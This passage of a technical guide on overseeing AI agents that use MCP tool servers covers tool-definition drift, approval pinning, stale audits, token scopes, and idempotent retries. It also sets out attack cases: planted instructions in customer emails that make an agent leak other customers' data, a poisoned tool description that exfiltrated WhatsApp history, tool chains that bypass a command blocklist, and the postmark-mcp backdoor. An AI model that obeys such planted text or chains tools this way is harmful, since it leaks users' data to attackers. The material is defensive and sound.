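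Errors in planning and in interpreting results rose by about a third, but malformed calls and poor tool choices did not increase significantly. A company that monitors only failed calls would therefore miss many of the additional errors.

The size of the decline is less certain. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could solve with the original tools, which gave the original versions an advantage. They also tested the three models on 50 real older versions of the servers, and scores were 12.3%, 11.7% and 4.1% lower than on the current ones. Since older versions lowered scores too, the decline probably shows that agents struggle when tools differ from those a task was designed for, rather than that updates are harmful in themselves. All three models have successors, which may cope better.

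### A valid call that changes meaning

Suppose that the lamp company's agent creates a repository, a storage area for source code, on the code host:

```json
{
  "name": "create_repository",
  "arguments": {"name": "lamp-shop"}
}
```

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports that when a call to GitHub's MCP server creates a repository without specifying whether it should be private, version 1.3.0 makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private.

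Upgrading makes this call safer, but the call becomes dangerous if the agent writes it using the newer definition and the older version runs it. For example, the agent reads in version 1.4.0 that repositories are private by default, so it leaves out the visibility argument, and an employee approves the call. Before the call runs, the company discovers a fault in the update and goes back to version 1.3.0, which makes repositories public by default. The call then publishes the web shop's source code. Neither checking the arguments nor comparing their fingerprint with the approved one reveals the problem, because the arguments haven't changed.

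The same thing can happen without a rollback if a company runs the old and new versions side by side during an update. Kim and Kang put two old and two new copies of the server behind software that distributed calls at random. Whenever a call based on the new definition reached an old copy, that copy requested a public repository. The researchers recorded these requests locally and created no real repositories.

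They also tested what happens when a tool changes while a call is waiting for permission. An OpenAI model running in Codex wrote a call to an artificial tool without naming a recipient, because the default recipient was safe. The researchers changed the default recipient and notified Codex of the new tool list. In all 12 trials, Codex kept the original arguments and the call went to the new recipient.

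Comparing definitions would have found that change, but it would not find every such change. Two versions of a reference server for the version-control program Git had the same relevant definition, but when given identical arguments, the older one created an unwanted file and the newer one rejected the call. Similarly, an older version of the database server DBHub altered a database even in read-only mode, while the newer version rejected the call.

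The simplest remedy is to state every value that matters in the call. Adding `private: true` produced a private repository in both GitHub versions. This remedy fails if the version that receives the call ignores the argument. For example, an older version of Microsoft's Azure server had no working option for keeping a service off the public network.

Kim and Kang propose a stricter system. It records which version of the tool the agent saw when it wrote the call, and lets a different version run the call only if an advance check has shown that that call will stay within what the user approved. They compared this system with three simpler policies on six approved calls whose original version, 1.4.0, was no longer running and whose only available replacement was version 1.3.0.

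| Policy | Calls with `private: true` | Calls without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on the approved version | None of 3 ran | None of 3 ran |
| Reject the replacement for all calls | None of 3 ran | None of 3 ran |
| Accept the replacement for all calls | All 3 ran | All 3 ran and were public |
| Check each call | All 3 ran | None of 3 ran |

The check needs someone to describe how the tool's source code handles its arguments. Four such descriptions, unchanged, covered 29 of 32 releases, and the system referred the other three for review. The check cannot detect effects that the description leaves out. It also requires control over which version receives a call. The lamp company has that control for the servers it runs, but not for the outside payments service. For that service, the company's gateway can refuse any call that omits an argument affecting money, recipients or visibility. The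 company can also store the tool definition's fingerprint and the reported server version with each approval, and ask the employee again if either has changed before the call runs.

### Pinning, compatibility and the SchemaCaps rule

Pinning means storing a fingerprint of an approved tool definition and asking for approval again when the definition no longer matches it. Microsoft's gateway specification, for example, defines a "drift alert" for a tool whose schema differs from its stored baseline. Pinning is simple and catches every change to the text it covers. But a corrected comma triggers the same request as a new way to redirect money, so pinning produces many requests.

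A compatibility check tests only whether an update would make any old calls invalid. This is the usual test in software development, where the main worry is that an update will break existing programs. It is badly suited to approval, because an update can keep every old call valid and still give the agent new powers.

Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands on a computer, made such an update:

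```text
0.1.34   execute_command(command, timeout_ms)
0.1.35   execute_command(command, timeout_ms, shell)
```

The new `shell` argument selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still works, so a compatibility check passes the update without an alert. But a company may have written its rules for the `command` argument with one interpreter in mind, and the same text can do something different in another interpreter, so those rules no longer determine what can run once the agent chooses the interpreter.

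Ameur and colleagues designed SchemaCaps to ask whether an update gives the agent more authority. The two tests look like this:

```text
Compatibility:   [S] ⊆ [S′]
SchemaCaps:      π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]
```

A tool's new argument schema is compatible with the old one only if it accepts every call that the old schema accepts.

K is the set of arguments that carry authority, meaning their values can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how the action runs. π_K[S] is the set of value combinations these arguments can take. SchemaCaps approves an update silently only if the old schema already allowed every combination that the new one allows.

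In Desktop Commander's old version, `shell` could only be absent, but the new version also allows it to contain any text. Because the new version allows values that the old one did not, SchemaCaps suspends the tool and asks the user.

Here is how the three approaches handle four changes to the refund tool:

| Change to `create_refund` | Pin the whole definition | Compatibility | SchemaCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
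| Reworded description | Asks | Silent | Silent |
| New optional `payout_account` | Asks | Silent | Asks |
| Maximum refund lowered from 100 to 50 euros | Asks | Asks | Silent |
| Refunds become store credit, with the same definition | Silent | Silent | Silent |

By default, SchemaCaps assumes that every argument carries authority. A company can mark arguments as harmless, such as a page number, to avoid unnecessary questions. Sorting arguments automatically by name would be risky. In the researchers' test, this method missed at least 40% of the arguments that carried authority, including one called `saveScript`, and a quarter of those it flagged were harmless.

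SchemaCaps also asks for approval again if a tool starts to accept arguments that its schema does not name, if a declared default changes, or if the program cannot tell whether the tool's authority has grown. But many servers apply defaults that do not appear in the schema, and SchemaCaps cannot detect changes to those. It also does not compare descriptions, so an instruction planted in a description would not be caught. The rule is hard to implement correctly. In a test on artificial schemas, an earlier version silently accepted 27 of 330 changes that increased authority. The corrected version accepted none.

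### How many questions each rule asks

Ameur and colleagues applied the rules to 604 releases of 39 MCP packages from January 2025 to September 2026, which gave 565 pairs of successive releases.

| Rule | Re-approvals of existing tools | Total with 907 new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 2,911 |
| Pin only the input schema | 1,197 | 2,104 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | 1,552 |
| Compatibility | 617 | 1,524 |

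Every rule requires approval for the 907 tools that a release added, because nobody has approved them yet. For existing tools, SchemaCaps requires about a third as many approvals as pinning whole definitions. It requires only 28 more than the compatibility check, but for different changes. Of 580 updates that kept all old calls valid, 412 also allowed some new value or argument. The compatibility check accepted all 412 without requiring approval, while SchemaCaps required approval for each one.

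Many of those 412 questions may have been unnecessary. The researchers checked the arguments by hand and confirmed that at least 76 updates added or widened an argument with real authority. They have not tested how many of the questions users would find worthwhile, and they warn that 645 questions could still lead people to approve without reading.

The changes were concentrated in a few packages. The 15 popular third-party servers accounted for 1,895 of the 2,004 re-approvals under full pinning, but only 228 of the 565 release pairs. The automatic labeller flagged 84 updates that kept old calls valid but gave an argument more authority, and 62 of these came from two packages. One of those packages, a server for automating mobile phones, added the same two file-path arguments to 37 tools. A person could review such a change once for the whole release instead of once per tool.

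The servers were not a random sample, and all run on the user's own computer. The figures are useful for comparing the rules, but they don't predict how often the lamp company's remote services will change.

### What host applications do when a definition changes

Ameur and colleagues also surveyed eight developer kits, host applications and scanners in September 2026. They found none that asks the user to approve a tool again after a change to its arguments lets it do more, though they could not tell from the documentation whether Claude Desktop and Cursor do. VS Code, a code editor, ties approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the change. Vercel's developer kit can report that a definition has changed, but developers have to switch this on. The scanner mcp-scan compared only descriptions, so it missed a new argument, and later versions dropped the comparison.

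ChatGPT, which was not in the survey, has a form of pinning. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, company workspaces keep a "frozen" copy of a server's tools and inputs after an administrator approves it. On Enterprise and Edu plans, administrators can compare changed tools with the old version, and new tools are off by default. But ChatGPT does not notify administrators when an update needs review. Until they review it, calls to a changed tool may fail, although they may still work if the change is backward-compatible, such as a new optional argument.

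Public ChatGPT plugins also use a stored copy. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez reports changing one tool description and finding that ChatGPT still showed the old one. According to the reply, even a changed description requires a new version and another review.

A tool's behavior can change even after its definition is frozen. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply explains that ChatGPT locks the tool list at submission but sends all calls to the developer's live server. The model may therefore write a call from an old definition while a newer version of the tool carries it out, which can change the call's meaning. One developer in the thread waited about two weeks for a review. According to the reply, developers commonly guard against this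 mismatch by keeping old tools working for several versions after adding new ones.

### Test calls for changes in behaviour

A tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same. A company can look for such changes by checking what the tool returns. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes a set of test calls when the company approves a tool and stores the answers. Later it repeats a secret selection of those calls and compares the answers, ignoring fields that naturally vary, such as timestamps. It rejects the tool if the differences exceed a limit. The selection is secret so that a dishonest server cannot answer the known tests correctly and change everything else.

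The researchers repeated their test calls on 59 tools from 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers even though the server versions were fixed, but none of the changes suggested malice. Three were weather tools that returned new content. A tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation drifted until its answers no longer matched the originals at all. The other three returned differently worded errors after a reinstallation, because a component they depended on had changed.

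In a separate experiment with 16 agent tasks, the researchers replaced some tools with versions that had the same definitions but returned wrong values. These values reached the agent in 15 tasks without test calls and in nine with them. A model judging the results scored every task as a success in all conditions, so a company that measured only task completion would have missed the errors.

The remaining errors came from two tools whose test calls never reached the altered behaviour. One depended on data that earlier calls had to create, and the other accepted only seven distinct test inputs. Running those tests more often would not have helped.

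Even when the tests can reach a change, a rare one takes many calls to find. If a tool's answers differ for a fraction φ of inputs, the chance that at least one of m random test calls reveals it is:

```text
1 − (1 − φ)^m
```

If the change affects 5% of inputs, eight calls have a 34% chance of revealing it, 32 calls have an 81% chance, and 90 calls have a 99% chance. Even when the calls reveal a change, the tool can still pass if the program allows small differences. In another test, changes to 5% of inputs passed on 14 of 22 local tools, even with the full set of up to 512 calls, because the limit on allowed differences was too loose. Chen and colleagues later developed stricter limits that caught smaller changes, but only after seeing these results.

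The lamp company could use this method for `find_customer` by creating a fictional customer and looking up the record every morning. It can't safely test `create_refund` this way, because each test would move money. The payments company may offer a test mode, but testing there shows only how the test mode behaves. For real refunds, the lamp company has to rely on its daily comparison of the payments service's records with the gateway log. Test calls also can't detect a tool that returns the right answer while secretly copying the customer's data elsewhere. If the tool was already faulty when the company stored the first answers, the program will miss the fault because it compares new answers with those.

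### Audits that were out of date when made

A company may rely on someone else's security audit of a server, but the audit is useful only while it describes the current server. Bharti runs a scanner that uses a language model to judge the descriptions in the MCP registry, and compared 18,543 of its verdicts with the descriptions then in the registry. In 747 cases (4%), the registry no longer contained the text the scanner had judged.

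Of the 747 outdated verdicts, 368 were for tool descriptions that publishers had changed after the audit. The other 379 were already out of date when the scanner made them, because it was reading an old copy of the registry. Only 13 of the 747 had expired, so expiry dates gave almost no protection. The scanner now rejects registry copies more than 24 hours old and marks a verdict as stale when the description's fingerprint no longer matches.

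Rechecking only the servers that change most often can miss most later changes. In Bharti's test, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions changed next. Past changes helped predict later ones, but only about 5% of servers had ever changed their description, so the ranking gave no basis for ordering the rest. The share caught fell to about 10% when new servers were counted too, because about half of the later changes came from servers that had joined the registry after the ranking.

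Bharti instead recommends comparing fingerprints and rechecking a description as soon as it changes, which would mean about 39 rechecks a day for the whole registry. A regular sweep of all servers would catch anything this misses. For about 19,000 servers, a weekly sweep requires about 2,700 checks a day and a monthly sweep about 630.

The figures on outdated verdicts come from one scanner whose records are not public, so other scanners may do better or worse. The figures cover only the short registry descriptions, not the tools they describe.

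The lamp company has only five services, so its gateway can fetch all their tool definitions every day and compare them with the approved ones. If the company buys an outside audit, it should ask for the server version, the date and the fingerprints of the definitions that the auditor examined. Without these, it cannot tell whether the audit covers the tools that its agent uses today.

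## Risks created by connecting many services

Connecting the lamp company's five services to one agent creates risks that no single service has, even if none of the services has changed since the company approved it. The agent holds a credential for each service, passes text from one to another, and does jobs that need several of them to work at once.

### Tokens that permit too much

An agent usually reaches a service with an access token, a string of characters that the service accepts in place of a password. Each token has scopes, which list the operations it permits. Anyone who steals a token can use it, so a token that permits every operation in a payments account is almost as useful to a thief as the account's password.

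Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a token that allows only low-risk reading and requesting more permissions when an operation needs them. The lamp company's agent would start with permission to look up payments, then request permission to make a refund when a complaint calls for one. A broad token is also harder to withdraw, because revoking it stops every job that depends on it.

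The same guidance includes a fallback that works against this advice. If a server doesn't indicate which scopes an operation needs, the host requests every scope the server lists, on the grounds that a general-purpose host can't judge which ones are needed and the user can decide. An employee who wants to keep working may well accept the whole list, so the company should choose the scopes for each service itself.

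A token that works at more than one service creates another risk. Suppose the calendar server and the payments server both accept the same company token. The calendar server receives that token with every call, so whoever controls the calendar server can use it to issue refunds. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) addresses this by binding each token to one server and requiring servers to reject tokens meant for another. It also forbids servers from forwarding the host's token to the service behind them, partly because that service's log could then show the wrong program as the source of the request. The server's author must implement these rules, but the lamp company can test the payments server by sending it the calendar token and checking that it refuses.

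When a host uses several login systems, an attacker who controls one of them may get the host to send them a login code issued by a legitimate system. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the host to check which system sent a response before using the code. This check works only if the legitimate system includes its name in the response, which the protocol recommends but doesn't require.

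### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The office agent becomes one if a stranger's email gets it to issue a refund. The stranger has no access to the payments service, but the agent does, and its request arrives with a valid credential.

Tool servers can be confused deputies too. The MCP guidance describes an attack on servers that pass requests on to another company's service. For example, a calendar server might pass requests on to the calendar company using one fixed identity for every application that calls it.

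1. The employee connects the office agent. The calendar company asks for her consent, and her browser stores a cookie that records it.
2. An attacker registers an application with the calendar server and sends her a link that starts the connection process.
3. She clicks the link. The calendar company finds the cookie, recognises the server's fixed identity and skips the consent question.
4. The calendar server sends a login code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that gives access to her calendar.

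The employee consented to the office agent, but the calendar company recorded consent for the calendar server as a whole. The calendar server should therefore ask the employee to consent to each application separately, before it contacts the calendar company. The consent request must show the application's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code.

In July, identifiers called handles replaced MCP's sessions, and they allow a simpler version of the attack. If a server stores a half-finished order under a handle, someone who guesses the handle could change the order. The server therefore has to check that the handle belongs to the caller.

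### Harmless calls that do harm together

Answering Maria Keller's complaint takes three abilities that are each acceptable alone:

| Call | Ability | Why the company allows it |
|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | Read text that a stranger wrote | The agent can't answer a complaint it hasn't read |
| `find_customer` | Read private data | The call changes nothing and the data stays with the agent |
| `send_email` | Send data out | Staff send such replies all day |

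Suppose a customer sends a complaint containing a planted instruction that makes the agent look up other customers and include their addresses in its reply. Every tool the agent uses is on the allowed list. A rule that checks recipients would also allow the reply, because the attacker is a customer and the reply goes to the address in their record. The call to `send_email` is harmful only because of what the agent read earlier.

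Removing any of the three abilities would prevent the leak, but it would also prevent the agent from handling complaints. Each new service may add another way for private data to leak. An agent could copy the data into a calendar invitation to an outside guest or into a public page on the code host, so guarding only email would leave those routes open.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. If each of the five services offers eight tools, the agent has 40 tools and 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs in which one tool's result could be passed to another. Of those pairs, 280 are within a single service. The other 1,280, or 82%, connect two different companies' software, and neither company is responsible for testing the pair.

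### Tool chains in public servers

In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for harmful combinations in 10,121 public MCP servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. They assumed that the servers were honest and that an attacker could only call the servers' tools.

SCAN-MCP first finds the code behind each tool. A language model then identifies where outside data enters that code and where it could do damage, for example by running a command. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether the first could supply data to the second or make the second usable. Ordinary software then keeps only chains of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end in a dangerous operation. Finally, the model writes a test for each remaining chain, whose effect a person can check.

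| | One tool | Chain of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from all 10,121 servers | 18,701 | 8,422 |
| Reports from a sample of 100 servers | 130 | 20 |
| Reports confirmed in the sample | 105 | 19 |

To confirm a report, an analyst ran the test on an isolated machine and looked for the predicted effect. The 19 confirmed chains came from nine of the 100 servers. The researchers also ran the last tool of each chain alone, with several variations of its input, and never reproduced the harm. This is good evidence that the earlier calls were necessary and that testing each tool separately would have missed the harm.

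Chains made up 31% of all reports, but the 8,422 reports are not confirmed flaws. Only 20 chain reports were checked, so the true share that are correct could plausibly be as low as 75%. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of the chain reports in the full set but none of the 20 in the sample, so the accuracy on large servers is unknown. SCAN-MCP also misses some chains. With its filters removed, it produced 96 chain reports for the 100 servers in the sample, and the researchers confirmed 27 of them.

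Three existing scanners found no chains in the sample, because they examined tools one at a time in the configurations tested. A language model that read the raw code without SCAN-MCP's other steps found six chains. So a clean result from an ordinary scanner is weak evidence that a server's tools are safe to use together.

In one confirmed case, a server blocked dangerous commands such as file deletion, but an attacker could use its file-writing tool to save a blocked command in a file and then run the file. In another, three of a browser server's tools together opened a web page, clicked its upload button and sent it a private file from the user's computer. The maker of a widely used browser server first told researchers that this problem was outside its security scope, then fixed it about two weeks later.

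SCAN-MCP doesn't examine chains that cross from one server to another, which make up most of the lamp company's possible pairs. The company's services don't share files the way the tools in these two cases could, but the agent can still connect them by copying any result in its conversation into a later call.

### Rules about where data may go

A data-flow rule allows or blocks a call based on where its contents came from. The simplest version keeps one flag for the whole task, which is set once the agent reads a stranger's text. After that, any call that sends data out needs a person's approval. The flag is easy to add and doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But an agent that answers complaints reads strangers' text on nearly every task, so the flag is set on nearly every task.

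Metere describes a rule based on levels of sensitivity. Each server has a level, such as public, internal or confidential, and the host compares it with the level that the data requires:

```text
allow only if rank(server) ≥ rank(data)
```

The lamp company could keep customer records off the code host by rating the records as confidential and the host as internal. The rule is weaker for mail. Staff write to customers about their orders, so the mail server needs clearance for confidential data, and it can then send that data to anyone. Metere leaves levels for individual tools to future work and content inspection to other software.

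A finer rule tracks individual values. This is difficult because a model mixes everything it reads, so any text it writes after reading the complaint may reflect a planted instruction. The host can avoid this problem for the values that matter most by supplying them itself. For example, the model requests an email to "the customer on order 88317", and the host takes the address from the customer database. A planted instruction can still affect the wording of the reply, but it can't supply an address. The host also has to fix the order number before the agent reads the complaint, or the instruction could make the agent name a different order.

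Stricter rules leave more work for people. Suppose the company receives 100 complaints a day, of which ten come from an address that isn't in the customer database and another five concern a gift that somebody else ordered.

| Rule | Replies the agent can send | Replies left to a person | Leak by email that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | Any customer's data to any address |
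| No sending after reading outside text | 0 | 100 | None |
| The host supplies the address | 90 | 10 | Other customers' data, to an attacker who is a customer |
| The host also limits lookups to the sender's own record | 85 | 15 | The sender's own data |

The last rule seems best for the lamp company. It stops the leak described above, and a person has to write only 15 replies a day instead of 100. It works because a complaint normally concerns one customer. An agent that compares many customers' orders for a sales report needs broader access, so the company should run that job in a separate session that can't read incoming mail or send anything outside.

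### Hostile servers and instructions in tool descriptions

Data-flow rules rely on tool servers doing what they claim. A hostile server can influence the agent before the agent calls any of that server's tools, because the model reads all the tool descriptions together. For example, an instruction about refunds in a calendar tool's description may affect how the agent uses the payments server. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case, disclosed by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a fact-of-the-day tool sent the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number.

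Wang and colleagues also describe servers that copy the name of another server's tool. If two servers both offer `send_email`, a host that identifies tools only by name may call the wrong one. Including the server's name in every rule and log entry, as Claude Code does, prevents this confusion. It doesn't prevent a separate attack that Wang and colleagues list, in which a server advertises its tool so persuasively that the model chooses it over others.

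A list of allowed tools only partly protects against instructions hidden in tool descriptions, because in Metere's design the server's full list of tools still influences the model's choices. The host should therefore also withhold the descriptions of unlisted tools from the model, and someone should read the remaining descriptions.

A hostile server can also exploit the login process, during which it supplies web addresses for the host to contact. These may include addresses inside the company's own network, where the host can make requests that an outsider could not. The host's error messages may then reveal the responses. The MCP guidance recommends blocking internal addresses and checking redirects.

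### The postmark-mcp backdoor

The best-documented attack of this kind used an npm package called `postmark-mcp`. In September 2025, Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses, warned that someone had published the package under its name. The first 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 secretly sent the attacker a copy of every outgoing email.

Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor in the Postmark-MCP package, reports that the attacker needed only one line of code. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, the stolen mail included password-reset links and invoices. The malicious version appeared on 17 September, and OSV, a public database of software flaws, listed it on 26 September as *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

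The package had more than 1,643 downloads before its removal from npm. This isn't a count of victims, because it covers all versions and may include repeat downloads by the same user. Koi writes of thousands of stolen emails, but the actual number depends on how many businesses used the last version for real mail.

Most of the checks in earlier sections would have missed this attack. The agent's call was correct, the employee would have seen the right recipient, and the gateway would have recorded that call. The tool's definition didn't need to change, so a stored fingerprint of it could still have matched. Blocking unknown network addresses would not have helped either, because the copies could have left through the real Postmark service.

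Two simple precautions could have worked. A company that had pinned the package version would have stayed on a harmless one until somebody reviewed the update, though the reviewer would have had to read the code to notice the new line. Companies could also have looked for the package in Postmark's documentation, where they would not have found it because Postmark had never published an MCP server on npm. Afterwards, comparing the mail service's delivery records with the gateway log would have revealed a second recipient. Postmark advised users to delete the package, search their mail logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email.

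### Timeouts, rate limits and half-finished jobs

Honest servers also fail. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, read public discussions of bugs in MCP servers on GitHub and identified 833 faults that appeared while a server was running. They sorted these into 11 categories and 27 subcategories. Three categories account for 58% of the faults:

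| Category | Faults | Example in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 192 | The refund fails, but the server reports success |
| Data and schemas | 147 | The customer lookup returns an empty address where the agent expects text |
| State and configuration | 143 | The server ignores a setting that limits refunds |

The researchers then surveyed 55 developers of MCP servers. 73% had experienced faults in running a tool, 67% in returning its result and 44% in handling timeouts. Only about 5% of the invited developers responded, and the researchers had chosen projects with many reported bugs, so the figures are more useful for identifying possible faults than for estimating how common they are.

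False reports of success are the worst of these faults for oversight. The agent tells Maria Keller that her money is on its way and the log records a completed refund, but no money has moved. The company could catch this by comparing its log with the payments service's records each day, but not by searching the log for errors.

Jobs that span several services often finish only in part. Suppose an agent has to refund 50 customers for a faulty batch of lamps and write to each of them. If each of the 100 calls independently has a 99% chance of success, all of them succeed only 37% of the time. A rate limit, which caps the number of calls a service accepts in a given period, could also stop the job after 30 refunds.

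The host should keep a list of the finished steps outside the model's conversation, so that the agent can continue with customer 31. It should also hold back each email until the matching refund has succeeded, because the company would be making a false promise if it sent the email and the refund then failed. If the email fails after the refund, the customer still has the money and is missing only the explanation.

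### Retries that repeat a payment

If an agent's refund job stops after 30 customers have been refunded and the agent restarts it from the beginning, those 30 customers are refunded twice. A single refund can also be issued twice if the reply is lost, because the host treats the call as failed and retries it.

tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* (2026) lists four places where an agent's retries can start. The code library that contacts the service may repeat a request, and so may the software around the tool or the program that runs the agent. The model may also propose the call again because the first result has dropped out of its context. These layers can multiply. If each of the first three makes up to three attempts, one refund could produce 27 requests.

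The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier for one piece of work that the sender attaches to the request. The service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result and doesn't repeat the work. A call with such a key might contain:

```json
"arguments": {
  "order_id": "88317",
  "amount": 48.00,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "idempotency_key": "call_7f3a"
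}
```

The host, not the model, has to add the key that lets a service recognize a repeated request. As Munjal pointed out in a conference talk, a model that retries may phrase its request slightly differently, and the service then treats it as a new one. The key also shouldn't consist of just the order number and amount. A customer who ordered two lamps at 48 euros each may be owed two identical refunds, and the service would mistake the second for a retry.

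IETF's *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), a draft internet standard, adds a fingerprint of the request's contents, which lets a service detect when somebody reuses a key for a different amount. It also requires services whose keys expire to publish how long they keep them. King Yew C, in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, notes that the draft has expired but that major payment services already support or require such keys. According to tianpan.co, the payments company Stripe keeps them for 24 hours. A host that resumes a failed job after a weekend therefore can't rely on the old key and should first check whether the refund already exists.

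MCP has no standard field for the key. Its request identifier can't be used instead, because the July revision requires a client that loses its connection to resend the call with a new identifier. *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026), a proposed change to the protocol, would have added a key to tool calls, but the proposal is now closed. The lamp company therefore depends on the payments server to accept a key as an ordinary argument and pass it to the payments service.

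Labelling a tool as safe to repeat does not prevent duplicate actions. Munjal describes a refund tool that carries this label even though repeating the call would pay the refund twice. TinyFish's *The Protocol Learned to Stop and Ask* points out that a call is also a retry when it resumes after the user has been asked a question. If the server reserved money before asking, it must recognise the second call or it will reserve the money twice.

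### Why an approval should not cover a repeat

Two identical calls can be one action or two, and the approval should follow the action:

| Event | Key | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The connection breaks and the host resends the refund | The same | The first approval still applies, because no second payment can result |
| The agent proposes the same refund again | A new one | A person decides again and sees that the customer already has her money |

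If the software stored the employee's approval as "refund 48 euros on order 88317", the agent could reuse it every time it proposed that call. Matching the fingerprint of the arguments would not prevent this, because the arguments are the same each time. A single-use code, like the one in Maria Keller's stored approval, prevents the reuse if the software ties it to one idempotency key.

Some services don't accept a key. If the mail service is one of them and the connection breaks while the agent is sending the reply, the host should search the sent folder before trying again. If it can't tell whether the email went out, it should ask the employee. A duplicate of a polite email does little harm, so the company might let the agent resend such emails automatically, but not retry refunds.

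### Admitting a new service

Suppose the lamp company wants to add a sixth service that tracks parcels. Before connecting it, somebody should establish who runs the server, choose the tools the agent needs, limit the credential and plan how to disconnect it. The result could be a short record:

```json
{
  "server": "parcels",
  "address": "https://mcp.parcels.example",
  "identity_checked": "linked from the carrier's own website",
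  "tools": {"track_parcel": "sha256:41be..."},
  "credential": {"scope": "tracking:read", "lifetime_minutes": 60},
  "may_receive": ["parcel_number"],
  "returns_outside_text": true,
  "responsible": "j.brandt",
  "review_by": "2027-06-01"
}
```

The fields `returns_outside_text` and `may_receive` address risks from combining services. A parcel tracking service may return delivery notes written by a stranger, which could contain planted instructions. The service needs only a parcel number, so the host can refuse any call that sends it more data.

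Metere proposes automating the identity check. The server publishes a short signed statement of who runs it and how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before the first call, the host checks that it trusts the signing key, that the key hasn't expired, that the key is authorized for that level of sensitivity, and that nobody has altered the statement. The statement can also name the web addresses at which it is valid, so that a server at another address can't reuse it. An encrypted web connection proves only that the host has reached a particular address, which an attacker could own.

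Metere tested the design mostly against simulated servers. The host accepted both valid statements and rejected all 12 invalid ones. It also rejected 31 disguised versions of tool names, such as names with invisible characters. In a larger test, a language model generated 27,025 different disguised names and 14,378 forged statements, and the host rejected them all. In a live check against Google's Gmail server, the host forwarded an allowed tool and blocked one that wasn't allowed.

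The large number of tests is weaker evidence than it seems. The host accepts a name only if it matches the list exactly, so testing 27,025 wrong names mostly repeats one test, and a model without the signing key can't produce a valid signature in any number of attempts. The hand-written tests were more informative because they revealed that an earlier version accepted a valid statement from the wrong address. Metere works for the company that makes the product. The tests also don't cover a properly admitted server that later becomes malicious.

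The scheme also needs servers to take part, and public servers don't yet publish such statements. For Gmail, Metere's host relies on a description that its own developers signed. The lamp company would have to do something similar by following a link from the carrier's website and storing the address it finds there. A server that runs on an employee's computer has the same access to that computer as the host application, unless the company puts the server in a sandbox. The MCP guidance requires hosts that install such servers with one click to show the exact command first.

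A credential that expires after an hour limits how long a thief can use it, unless the thief can renew it. Metere's signed statements have no expiry date of their own, and a way to withdraw a compromised signing key is still future work. Until that exists, the company would have to remove the key from each host by hand.

To disconnect the parcel service, the company should revoke the token at the carrier as well as deleting the service from the host's settings, since a copy of the token elsewhere would otherwise keep working. It should then cancel pending approvals, remove the allow rules and close any open sessions. Trying these steps with a test account before the service goes into use would show how long they take and whether a call with the old token still succeeds.

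## What the oversight costs to run and maintain

Every check takes somebody's time or money. A company can estimate the yearly total by adding six items:

```text
yearly cost = reviews × cost per review
            + false blocks × cost per false block
            + re-approvals × minutes each × cost per minute
            + testing
            + log storage
            + incident response
```

Reviews, false blocks and log storage grow with the number of calls. Re-approvals and most of the testing grow with the number of connected services and how often their owners release new versions. Incident response grows with all three. If the lamp company receives twice as many complaints, its agent makes twice as many calls, but the payments server changes no more often. A parcel-tracking service needs upkeep even in a month when the agent never calls it.

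Each service also needs repairs. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) found recurring maintenance work where programs connect, such as in the settings a host uses to start a server. Some repairs changed one file, while others needed coordinated changes to several.

### What one review costs

When a model reviews an agent's actions, it uses tokens and makes the agent wait. *AgentBouncer*, *SAFETY SENTRY*, *StepGuard*, *ToolFence* and *StateMirror* (all 2026) measured these effects in research systems. Two of the tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that includes email and bank payments, so they are closer to office work than the coding tests.

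| Source | Tasks | Measured cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| *StepGuard* | AgentDojo | 0.6 seconds and about 195 tokens per call, or 7% of task time |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | 277 tool-use steps | 1.57 seconds per step, against 3.75 for the agent's own work |
| *ToolFence* | AgentDojo | Task time rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds |
| *AgentBouncer* | Coding | Task time rose from 60 to 108 seconds, and cost by 38% |
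| Model judges tested in *StateMirror* | Coding | 14.5 to 17.7 seconds and 1,900 to 19,200 tokens per action |

The models, machines and tasks differed, so the table shows a range but doesn't rank the systems. Much of the difference depends on how often a system uses a model. ToolFence uses none when a call matches a plan and values fixed in advance. AgentBouncer averaged 7.8 model decisions per task, whereas a similar system, AgentSentinel, averaged 63.7 and raised the cost by 364%. StateMirror's own check uses no model and typically takes 1.5 milliseconds, but it checks only whether a call fits the actual state of the project, not whether the user authorised it.

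The wait matters little for the lamp company. Reviewing all four calls in Maria Keller's case would add about six seconds at SAFETY SENTRY's speed and about a minute at the speed of the slowest judges, and the employee may take much longer than that to answer the approval prompt.

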